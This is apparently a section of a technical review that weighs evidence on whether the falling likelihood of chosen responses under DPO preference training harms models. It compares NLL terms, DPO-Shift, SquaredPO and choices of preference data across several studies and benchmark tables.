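Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure on the model, but in the usual derivation a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. The Mistral results fit the usual reading. Assuming that the reported margins include the factor β, as DPO's margin does, dividing them by β gives how far training separated the two responses. A margin of 1.4 at a β of 0.0005 is a separation of 2,800 log units, while a margin of 8.3 at a β of 0.1 is a separation of 83. The runs that Pollanen considers low-pressure therefore probably changed the model the most, and comparing margins across values of β obscures this.

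### The case against relative ranking

Lin and Han (2026) argue in *Surgical Post-Training* that comparing two responses is the wrong kind of supervision for reasoning. Such comparisons may be enough for creative writing, but a solution to a reasoning problem is either correct or incorrect. They want training to make correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely, but DPO can reduce its loss just by making incorrect solutions less likely.

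To test this, they collected about 4,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few edits as possible. The corrected version became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Their simplest alternative to DPO, binary cross-entropy (BCE), treats the two responses separately:

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_w))-\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta(y_l))$$

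BCO, a variant of BCE, subtracts a running average of the rewards from the rewards of both chosen and rejected responses, which keeps the gradients from vanishing too early. Reward-SFT uses only the first term of BCE, so it never trains on rejected responses. The table gives percentage scores for six mathematics benchmarks combined, the board game Connect4, and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

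| Training | Mathematics | Connect4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| BCE | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| BCO | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

The mathematics results support the argument. DPO produced almost no improvement, and late in training its chosen reward stalled while the rejected reward fell steeply. BCE and BCO gained about 5 points from the same pairs. This is decent evidence that absolute supervision works better for mathematics, at least with pairs that differ in only a few steps.

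Lin and Han's results are weaker evidence that a falling likelihood does harm. The chosen reward they describe stopped growing, and accuracy stayed level instead of dropping. Reward-SFT raised the chosen likelihood, yet its mathematics score fell by 1.5 points. They attribute this drop to a "pull-up" effect, in which raising the likelihood of one response also raises that of a rejected response that shares most of its text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they saw the same effect under ordinary SFT, which gained 3.7 points.

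The case against DPO also seems limited to mathematics. DPO almost tripled the Connect4 score and did about as well as BCE, even though the pairs contained no board games. Choosing moves in Connect4 is also a form of reasoning, so the claim that relative ranking is insufficient for reasoning is too broad.

### Where plain DPO improves reasoning

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a recipe much like the Eurus one and got better results. They trained models to translate problems into logical formulas and check them with the Z3 solver. They first used SFT on successful attempts, then plain DPO with successful attempts as the chosen responses. Across 37 benchmarks, DPO raised accuracy over SFT from 96.0% to 97.0% for a 4B model, from 97.2% to 97.7% for a 9B model, and from 98.9% to 99.5% for a 27B model.

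These scores leave little room for improvement, but the 4B model's accuracy also rose on five harder benchmarks, from 58.5% after SFT to 60.3% after DPO. Using the same amount of compute for more SFT gave 59.1% and matched DPO on the share of problems solved in all four attempts. DPO's advantage over more SFT was therefore small, but DPO after SFT did not damage reasoning as it had in Eurus.

Oh and colleagues compared several training losses on seven mathematics benchmarks. They sampled eight solutions to each training problem. The results below are percentages.

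| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | KTO | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 40.8 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 25.0 |

DPO improved the first model's accuracy by 9 points, far more than SFT did, and did not reduce accuracy on any of the three models. The losses designed to keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling had no consistent advantage over DPO. DPOP was better than DPO on one model and clearly worse on the other two. RPO, which adds an NLL term to DPO, beat DPO on only one model, by less than 0.1 points. If a falling chosen likelihood were the main obstacle to learning mathematics, DPOP should have done better.

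In the same experiments, Oh and colleagues tested more directly whether accuracy can rise while correct solutions become less likely. They trained the models with Off-RL, a loss designed to raise the length-normalised probability of correct solutions and lower that of incorrect ones. Both the correct and incorrect solutions in the training data became less likely, yet the average score for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 38.8% to 46.3%. The forward-KL identity predicts some fall in the probability of the correct solutions, because they are the starting model's own samples. The model can still solve more problems if it generates other correct solutions.

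When Oh and colleagues continued Off-RL training on the Llama model, accuracy improved at first but eventually dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to suppressing incorrect solutions too much, along with the steps those solutions share with correct ones. Their method estimates where training is heading and weakens the updates against incorrect solutions before those solutions become very improbable. It kept training stable and raised the Qwen3-4B-Base average to 51.8%, with most of the gain coming from the weaker updates. This suggests that suppressing incorrect solutions can cause both the fall in likelihood and the eventual loss of accuracy, so the two could occur together even if the fall in likelihood itself did little harm.

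## Experiments that stop the chosen likelihood from falling

Several groups have changed DPO's loss to stop or slow the fall in chosen likelihood, with mixed results. Adding an NLL term greatly improved a model that still had much to learn from the chosen responses, but slightly harmed one that had already trained on many similar responses. In chat, weak measures to keep the chosen likelihood up made little difference, and strong ones made models worse.

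### What an NLL term changes

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens and α is the weight of the NLL term. The earlier gradient analysis shows what the term does. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again standing for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $c=\beta\sigma(-m)$, a small step on one pair changes them by approximately

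$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\approx\eta\left[\left(c+\tfrac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\right)\|g_w\|^2-c\,g_w\cdot g_l\right]$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\approx\eta\left[\left(c+\tfrac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\right)g_w\cdot g_l-c\,\|g_l\|^2\right]$$

The term adds $\alpha/|y_w|$ to the upward push on the chosen response. Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment used a β of 0.1 and an α of 1. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens. At the start of training, $c$ is 0.05 and the added push is 0.005, a tenth as large. But $c$ shrinks as the margin grows, while the added push stays the same. The two are equal at a margin of about 2.9, and at a margin of 5 the added push is about seven times as large. Late in training, the update is mostly SFT on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

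When the two responses share much of their wording, $g_w\cdot g_l$ in the second formula is positive, so the NLL term has the side effect of raising the rejected response's likelihood.

### Two mathematics experiments

In April 2024, Pang and colleagues tested the NLL term on Llama-2-70B-chat, a general assistant. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The model failed some problems every time, so they added the dataset's human-written solutions to the correct ones. They used the resulting 55,000–60,000 pairs to train one model with DPO and another with DPO plus the NLL term. They ran similar experiments on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

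In September 2024, Xiong, Shi and colleagues reported a similar comparison with the opposite result in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. Their model, an instruction-tuned Gemma-1.1-7B, solved problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading its output. They trained it with three epochs of SFT on 510,000 worked solutions, then three rounds of DPO. In each round, the latest model produced most of the solutions and served as the reference model. Their loss excludes the text that the Python interpreter returns, because the model did not write it.

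The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Llama results are from Pang and colleagues and the Gemma results from Xiong and colleagues. The Gemma model with three epochs of SFT had up to three rounds of preference training, and the other models had one.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | DPO with NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K | 55.6 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat after SFT on chosen solutions | GSM8K | 65.2 | 60.3 | 73.1 |
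| Llama-2-70B-chat | MATH | 12.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, three epochs of SFT | GSM8K | 77.5 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, three epochs of SFT | MATH | 46.1 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, 100 steps of SFT | GSM8K | 50.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, 100 steps of SFT | MATH | 23.7 | 27.9 | 30.1 |

On GSM8K, the Llama model's chosen likelihood fell under plain DPO but rose with the NLL term, while the margin grew in both cases. Accuracy was 11.3 points higher with the term. The test has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of that difference is less than 2 points, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

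The results on the other two benchmarks, MATH and ARC-Challenge, are harder to reconcile with the view that a falling chosen likelihood harms the model. Under plain DPO, the chosen likelihood barely rose on either benchmark. DPO still left the MATH score unchanged, and adding the NLL term raised it by 5.3 points. A falling likelihood can't explain DPO's poor result on MATH, because the likelihood didn't fall there.

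Imitating the chosen responses explains much of the benefit. On GSM8K, SFT on the chosen solutions alone raised accuracy by 9.6 points and DPO alone raised it by 6.2, a total of 15.8, compared with 17.5 when both losses were used together. On ARC-Challenge, the separate gains were 2.0 and 5.0 points, and the combined gain was 7.0. On MATH, the separate effects add up to 4.2 points, and the combined gain was 5.2. These combined gains are about what we would expect if each loss helped and neither interfered with the other.

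But the two did interfere when SFT came before DPO. DPO lowered the SFT model's accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 10.5% on MATH, although it raised ARC-Challenge accuracy from 79.8% to 83.5%. The chosen likelihood on GSM8K also fell more steeply after SFT. This is the study's best evidence for the damage view, because DPO made a model worse at mathematics while making its correct solutions less likely. With the NLL term, the SFT model reached 73.1% on GSM8K, the same as the model without SFT. The term may have prevented the damage, or it may have continually retrained the model on what DPO was making it forget.

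In Xiong and colleagues' main experiment, plain DPO improved accuracy by 6.4 points on GSM8K and 5.1 on MATH, and adding the term reduced each gain by about 2 points. These losses are only about 1.5 times their standard errors, so the harm is less certain than the benefit in Pang and colleagues' experiment. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probability of the chosen responses was −126 with the term and −166 without it, while that of the rejected responses was −222 with the term and −350 without it. The model trained with the term was therefore less accurate even though its chosen likelihood was higher.

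These two likelihoods are hard to compare directly because the chosen responses differed between the runs. By the third round, each run was training on solutions that its own earlier models had written. Xiong and colleagues also don't give starting values, so we can't tell how far either likelihood had fallen.

### Why the results differ

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the NLL term helps when the starting model is underfitted, meaning that it could still learn more from the training solutions. Pang and colleagues started from a general assistant, while the Gemma model had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions. To test this explanation, Xiong and colleagues gave another copy of Gemma only 100 steps of SFT, enough for it to learn to use Python. The NLL term then raised accuracy by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH.

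This is good evidence that the starting model matters, and it fits the idea that the term works through imitation. However, the test of the underfitted model lasted one round and the main experiment lasted three, so the starting model was not the only difference. Underfitting also has to mean more than a lack of SFT, because the term helped Pang and colleagues' Llama model even after SFT on the chosen solutions. That model clearly still had a lot to learn at 65.2%, since four rounds of training with the term brought Llama to 81.6%.

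Their other explanation is that the NLL term makes the model's output less varied. When a model writes its own training data, repeating the same solutions leaves it fewer new ones to learn from. With the term, the best model came from the second round. If the table reports that model's scores, it scored only 0.8 points lower on GSM8K and 0.2 lower on MATH than plain DPO did after two rounds. Most of the difference appeared in the third round, when plain DPO kept improving and the version with the term did not.

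The log-probabilities also suggest that the NLL model's solutions are less varied. The average log-probability of a model's own samples is the negative of its entropy, so values closer to zero indicate more concentrated output. Another of Xiong and colleagues' experiments shows that variety matters. They normally took a third of the solutions from the previous round's model. When they used only the latest model, MATH accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.5%, the same accuracy as with the NLL term. But they did not measure the variety of the NLL model's solutions, so reduced variety is a plausible but unproven explanation for its lower accuracy.

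Such a collapse isn't inevitable either. With the term, the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' model on GSM8K rose in each of four rounds, from 73.1% to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. They sampled at a higher temperature in the last two rounds, which makes solutions more varied and may have offset any loss of variety.

The amount of training may also have contributed. In early tests with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Xiong and colleagues found that reasoning collapsed after a few steps of plain DPO. They avoided this with a rate of $4\times10^{-7}$, and their best checkpoints usually came after 150–600 steps. Pang and colleagues used a rate of $7\times10^{-7}$ for up to 5,000 steps, though with batches half the size. This gave plain DPO more opportunity to degrade, which would make the NLL term look more useful. Choosing the best checkpoint on held-out problems should have limited this effect.

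Xiong and colleagues also describe the term as a form of pessimism, which keeps a model near responses known from the data to be good. Pessimism is useful when the training signal is unreliable away from the data. Answers to mathematics problems can be checked, so caution helps less there and limiting exploration does more harm.

A cleaner test would stop the fall but add no imitation when the likelihood isn't falling. DPOP comes close because it acts only when the likelihood drops, and its results in Oh and colleagues' experiments were mixed. Those results and the Gemma result make it unlikely that the falling likelihood is the main obstacle to learning mathematics in general, though it may still have harmed the Llama model.

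### Different amounts of support

Shi and colleagues trained their 7B model on UltraFeedback with three values of β and four weights for the NLL term. At some values of β, the term hardly changed either the chosen likelihood or the win probability. Where it did raise the likelihood, quality did not reliably improve, and a heavier weight could push the likelihood past the middle range where their models did best. They found similar patterns with IPO, and with a 35B model on their in-house data.

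Shi and colleagues conclude that the NLL term is a tool for regulating likelihood. The grid doesn't rule out a separate benefit from imitation, though. Imitation training works by raising the likelihood of the responses it imitates, so a term too weak to change that likelihood is probably too weak to teach the model anything. The runs in which nothing changed therefore can't show whether the term affects quality only through likelihood.

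Quality did not rise with the strength of the term that holds up the chosen likelihood. If every fall in that likelihood did harm, a stronger term should have improved quality until the fall stopped. As in the other runs, output was more varied when the chosen likelihood was lower, so holding the likelihood up can remove useful variety.

### Weakening the push on rejected responses

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, support the chosen likelihood without any extra imitation. They multiply the implicit reward of the rejected response by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

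$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w)-f\,\hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Suppose both implicit rewards fall together to $-R$. Under DPO, the margin is zero for any $R$, so the loss does not change. With $f=0.95$, the quantity inside the brackets is $-0.05R$, so the loss increases with $R$ and penalizes a joint fall in the two likelihoods.

The change has a cost. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with one step of DPO, a step with their loss changes the chosen log-probability by an amount proportional to

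$$(1-f)\,g_w\cdot g_l$$

and changes the separation between the two responses by an amount proportional to

$$(1-f)\,(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2)$$

The first expression is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, which was true of 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs for an SFT version of Llama 3-8B. The second was negative for 81.7% of pairs. Lowering $f$ therefore usually protects the chosen response's likelihood but teaches the model less about the difference between the two responses.

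They found this trade-off when they trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen2-7B on UltraFeedback. As $f$ decreased, the chosen likelihood rose, but the implicit reward ranked fewer test pairs correctly. With $f=0.99$, the chosen likelihood was clearly higher than under DPO, while the ranking accuracy was nearly unchanged. The table shows some of their MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4o assigned out of 10.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
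|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.640 | 5.880 |
| $f=0.5$ | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| $f=0.65$ | 6.314 | 6.494 |
| $f=0.8$ | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| $f=0.9$ | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| $f=0.95$ | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| $f=1$ (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

The strongest support, $f=0.5$, made chosen responses most likely but gave the worst results of any preference training in the table, with both models scoring well below DPO. This is good evidence that a higher chosen likelihood is not enough to make a better chat model, and that the lost separation matters.

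It is less clear whether mild support helps. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, including some in which $f$ changed during training. Seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen, by at most 0.23 and 0.17 points on MT-Bench. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the best of 16 settings will often beat a baseline by chance. The best setting also differed between the two models.

Their other evidence favours the method by design. They report a perplexity of 4.475 on chosen test responses with $f=0.95$, compared with 18.996 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so chosen tokens were typically about four times as likely under their method. The method aims to raise that likelihood, but a higher likelihood doesn't show that the model's own responses were better. In a separate test of win rates, settings with $f$ near 1 consistently beat DPO,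 but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and took closeness to it into account, which favours a model that stays nearer to the dataset's responses.

Yang and colleagues also noticed that DPO's responses were generally longer and less meaningful, while their own method's were more concise. They did not report response lengths, but the observation fits the evidence that DPO makes responses longer.

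One of their runs tested the opposite change, setting $f=1.05$ so that lowering both likelihoods together reduces the loss. Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text, which shows that a fall can be disastrous when the loss rewards it without limit. Ordinary DPO allows a joint fall but doesn't reward it, so this result is little evidence about the smaller falls in successful runs.

### Making large changes more costly

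In February 2026, Pipano and colleagues introduced SquaredPO, which replaces the penalty in the RLHF objective. Let $t$ be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The usual penalty comes from the function $f(t)=t\log t$. They show that other functions also lead to a loss like DPO's, with $\beta f'(t)$ in place of the implicit reward.

One condition is that $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every response some probability. To resist displacement, the function must also be lowest at $t=1$ or above. The usual function, which is lowest at $1/e$, fails this condition. SquaredPO uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. The implicit reward then becomes

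$$\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}$$

This reward falls much faster than DPO's as a response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.01, as in their experiments, and the chosen likelihood doesn't change. To reach a margin of 1, DPO has to make the rejected response $e^{100}$ times less likely, while SquaredPO has to make it only about 30 times less likely.

$\log t/t$ is never more than $1/e$, so raising the chosen likelihood can add at most 0.0037 to the margin. SquaredPO therefore barely rewards a higher chosen likelihood. It mainly limits the fall, by letting the model reach a given margin with much less suppression and by heavily penalising large falls in the chosen likelihood.

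The method slowed the fall but did not stop it. After one pass through TL;DR, chosen summaries were still less likely on average than at the start, but the extreme drops seen under DPO were absent. Of the responses that fell in the first pass, only 4.21% fell again in each of the next three passes, compared with 99.63% under DPO. For the smaller Qwen model, the figures were 1.64% and 35.57%. These percentages do not measure how large the falls were.

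Less displacement brought no clear improvement after one pass. Without length control, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 24.8% for DPO and 24.5% for SquaredPO, about as close as the length-controlled rates. On MT-Bench, SquaredPO did slightly better on coding and worse on science and engineering questions. Pipano and colleagues used standard settings for DPO and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so tuning might have improved its results.

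SquaredPO helped only with longer training, when the DPO model deteriorated and the SquaredPO model did not. But DPO after a single pass was at least as good as SquaredPO at any point, so stopping early would have avoided the problem too. Because SquaredPO also limits changes to rejected responses, we can't tell how much of the protection came from limiting changes to chosen ones.

### Damage with a steady likelihood

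DPO can harm a model even when the chosen likelihood stays nearly steady. In November 2026, Yuan described a 4B model that lost 30 points at classifying queries while an SFT term held the chosen reward nearly flat.

The damage came early and varied between runs. Yuan trained the model with eight random seeds and fixed the analysis plan before running six of them. Sorting accuracy started at 93.8%, dropped to 85.2% within the first 20 of 180 training steps, and averaged 58.7% when the margin reached about 3. It then recovered slightly to 63.6%, but the final results ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%.

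When the margin was about 3, the model gave an invalid label for 19.6% of queries, often one it had invented in the style of the real labels, such as "REPORT_PER_ANALYSIS". Invalid labels later became less common, but the share of queries with a valid but wrong label kept rising on average, from 14.8% at step 20 to 25.8% at the end.

Yuan also found that the log-probability per token of correct answers fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for structured tool calls and 1.47 for sorting. Accuracy losses followed the same order but were not proportional to these drops. Accuracy on tool calls fell by only 3.5 points, even though correct calls became much less likely.

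The likelihood of wrong answers helps explain this. On the extraction task, Yuan measured the likelihood of answers that named the wrong company or the wrong section of a filing. It fell two to three and a half times as much as the likelihood of correct answers, so the correct answers stayed more likely than the wrong ones. Accuracy depends on that ordering, so it can hold up even when correct answers become less likely. Yuan did not make this comparison for the other tasks, so it isn't known whether correct labels became less likely than wrong ones there.

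The cause of the damage is unknown. Rejected responses became far less likely, by a factor of about a million per token in the compressed version of the model that Yuan trained, and this could have affected other tasks. The SFT term could also have done harm, because about two-thirds of the chosen responses were roughly 200 words long, while the sorting task required a single short label. However, the invalid answers were mostly made-up labels rather than long explanations, which is evidence against the second possibility.

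A run without the SFT term, which Yuan leaves to future work, would help to show whether the term gave some protection or contributed to the damage. The model was also small, and training adjusted only 0.034% of its parameters, so the amount of damage may be different when training all the parameters.

### Why developers add the term

Developers of large models adopted the NLL term early. According to Shi and colleagues, the teams behind Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 added it to stabilise training by preserving the desired format of responses and preventing the chosen likelihood from dropping. Pipano and colleagues list the Nemotron-4 report among the papers that document this drop. Yuan describes DPO with an SFT term as a common choice in practice.

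More recent open recipes differ in whether they modify DPO. The Sequent-Prover developers used plain DPO after SFT, while the Limite 1B and TeleChat2 reports describe the changes mentioned earlier to how DPO handles length and end-of-sequence tokens.

The popularity of the NLL term is only weak evidence that the fall does harm. DPO already computes the log-probability of the chosen response, so adding the term takes almost no extra computation. Because a failed training run of a very large model is expensive, a developer might reasonably include the term as a precaution without knowing whether it is needed. A team that wants consistent formatting also has reason to use the term to keep training on well-formatted responses, even if the falling likelihood is harmless.

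The NLL term is an imperfect safeguard. In Yuan's runs, up to a fifth of the sorting answers had an invalid label even with the term, and it lowered the scores of Xiong and colleagues' well-trained model. Shi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adjusting regularisation during training according to the model's entropy instead of giving the NLL term a fixed weight. This would allow some fall in the chosen likelihood while the output is still becoming usefully more varied.

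## Experiments that change the preference pairs

The same fall in chosen likelihood can accompany either improvement or damage, depending on the preference pairs. DPO has improved models by training them on chosen responses that were worse than the models' own. It has also made models refuse fewer unsafe requests when most of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

### How much chosen quality matters

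A chosen response can demonstrate something the model cannot yet do, such as prove a particular theorem. Making that response less likely defeats the purpose of training on it. But if the chosen response is only the better of two poor answers, making it less likely may help.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the quality of each response matters. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but no preference training. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on different combinations. The table gives, in per cent, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

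| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while worse rejected responses raised it by only 2.9. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, worse rejected responses had no consistent effect. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

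Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the quality gap between them, so these runs alone can't show whether chosen quality or the gap matters. In another experiment, better chosen responses with a similar gap raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1–8.7 points, while a wider gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8–1.4. This is good evidence that chosen quality matters for chat, but on GSM8K, training on the best chosen responses scored only 1.1 points higher than training on the low-quality ones.

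These comparisons measure performance, not likelihood, but one of the paper's theorems connects the two. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. When β is small, the weight $c$ on each pair is close to β/2, so the average step moves the parameters along the average of $g_w$ minus the average of $g_l$. The second average is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

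What remains is approximately SFT on the chosen responses, which should raise their likelihood. In a test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8% for continued SFT on the same chosen responses. With pairs like these, the model learns mainly by imitating the chosen responses, so a fall in their likelihood would be a bad sign.

### Learning from weak pairs

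*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could write something better than either. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response.

| Training | Headings in chosen | Headings in rejected | Headings written afterwards |
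|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model towards writing three headings. DPO, with the same chosen responses, moved it far past three, until it made nearly every word a heading. A model that writes 81 headings will rarely write three, so DPO probably made responses like the chosen ones much less likely, even though the model was doing more of what the pairs rewarded.

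Another result from Pan and colleagues helps explain this. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 3 in chosen responses, 2 in rejected ones and 5.9 under the reference model. Each extra heading multiplies the ratio in brackets by 1.5, and the best policy writes $5.9\times1.5^{1/\beta}$ headings on average. With β at 1, the average is 8.9, and the probability of exactly three headings drops from 9.4% to 1.7%. With β at 0.1, the average is about 340. The model therefore follows the preference partly by lowering the likelihood of typical chosen responses, but a small β can make this shift absurdly large.

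Pan and colleagues interpret their formula differently. They argue that DPO is unlikely to produce responses much better than the chosen ones, because the best policy is $\pi_w$ when β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. However, with the smaller values of β that developers normally use, the best policy under the formula goes beyond $\pi_w$.

Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern with real differences in quality. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5. Reversing the preference can also remove the benefit. When they paired the model's own responses with those of a smaller Llama model, training it to prefer its own raised the average to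 64.3, while training it to prefer the smaller model's lowered the average to 63.2.

In a larger experiment, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer responses from a 3B Qwen model over those from a 1.5B one. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 pairs, which came from much stronger models. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 36.1, about the same as with the best pairs in the other study.

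The two studies started from the same model but differ in emphasis. Geng and colleagues found that gains grew with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and that improving the chosen responses beyond the starting model's level added little. The benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement, since the quality of the chosen responses made the largest difference on AlpacaEval. Both sets of results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every chosen response is an ideal answer that training should preserve.

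### Strong pairs that did harm

Geng and colleagues also found preference pairs that made the model worse. They built 21 datasets from seven Qwen models of different sizes, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. Only two of these datasets lowered Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score from its starting point. Both paired the 72B model's responses with those of another model, the 32B in one case and the 14B in the other. The likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during these two runs.

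The two failures suggest that a fall in the chosen response's likelihood is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. This fits the view of the chosen response as a demonstration. But responses from the 72B model did no harm when the rejected response came from a much smaller model, so strong chosen responses alone don't cause the damage. A small quality gap also gives the model little to learn, and similar responses make a fall more likely. It is unclear whether the chosen likelihood also fell in the successful runs, so the failures don't show that the fall caused the damage.

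### On-policy and off-policy pairs

The source of the pairs also affects the outcome. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) began with a toy model that has four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses are each the best answer to one prompt, four serve only as rejected responses, and two never appear in training. The researchers gave responses a starting probability of 0.12 to imitate on-policy data or 0.02 to imitate off-policy data, and tried all four combinations for the chosen and rejected responses.

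Training worked best when both responses in each pair were on-policy. The probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6, and little probability went to unseen responses. But with longer training, the chosen responses began to lose probability even in this setting.

Yan and colleagues explain the advantage by how quickly the rejected response's probability falls. As that probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to it grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen response shrinks. An off-policy rejected response starts closer to zero, so it reaches this stage sooner. The explanation is weaker than it looks, because a network doesn't adjust the probabilities of whole responses directly. With respect to log-probabilities, the derivatives for the two responses are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Yan and colleagues find in their appendix that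 the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size.

They repeated the comparison on mathematics with two Baichuan2 models. For on-policy pairs, they sampled eight solutions to each problem and had GPT-4 pick the best and worst. For off-policy pairs, they used the dataset's own solutions as the chosen responses and solutions from a smaller Qwen model as the rejected ones. The table gives the change in the chosen responses' log-probability per token and the percentage of MATH test problems for which GPT-4 gave the solution full marks.

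| Chosen | Rejected | 13B: change | 13B: MATH | 33B: change | 33B: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | | 6.0 | | 25.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | −0.050 | 7.9 | −0.003 | 29.9 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | +0.051 | 4.8 | +0.158 | 29.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | +0.068 | 4.3 | +0.002 | 28.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | +0.085 | 3.2 | +0.057 | 28.6 |

The chosen likelihood fell only with fully on-policy pairs, which gave the best MATH score for both models. In the other three 13B runs, the chosen likelihood rose and the model scored lower on MATH than before training. On a second test, SuperCLUE-Math, the 33B run with the largest rise scored 7.3 points lower than the model had before training. So a rising chosen likelihood doesn't prevent a model from getting worse, even at mathematics.

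The falls were small, however, and provide little evidence about the steep ones in other studies. A small fall is also unsurprising for a model's own samples, given the forward-KL identity. For the 33B model, the differences between the four MATH scores are within sampling error. The "on-policy" responses for the 13B model came from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues consider this close enough because both models had the same training data.

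They attribute the success of on-policy pairs to a slower fall in the likelihood of the rejected responses. This explanation fits the best run but not the order of the others, because the 13B run with the second-slowest fall had the lowest MATH score.

Yan and colleagues compared how well DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, improve instruction following by having models write Chinese poems and slogans under strict rules. DPO improved the 33B model on all seven measures, and PPO beat DPO on six of them. For example, the score for following a poem's tone pattern rose from 0.60 to 0.75 with DPO and to 0.82 with PPO. The experiment didn't compare on-policy with off-policy pairs, so it isn't evidence about the effect of the data's source.

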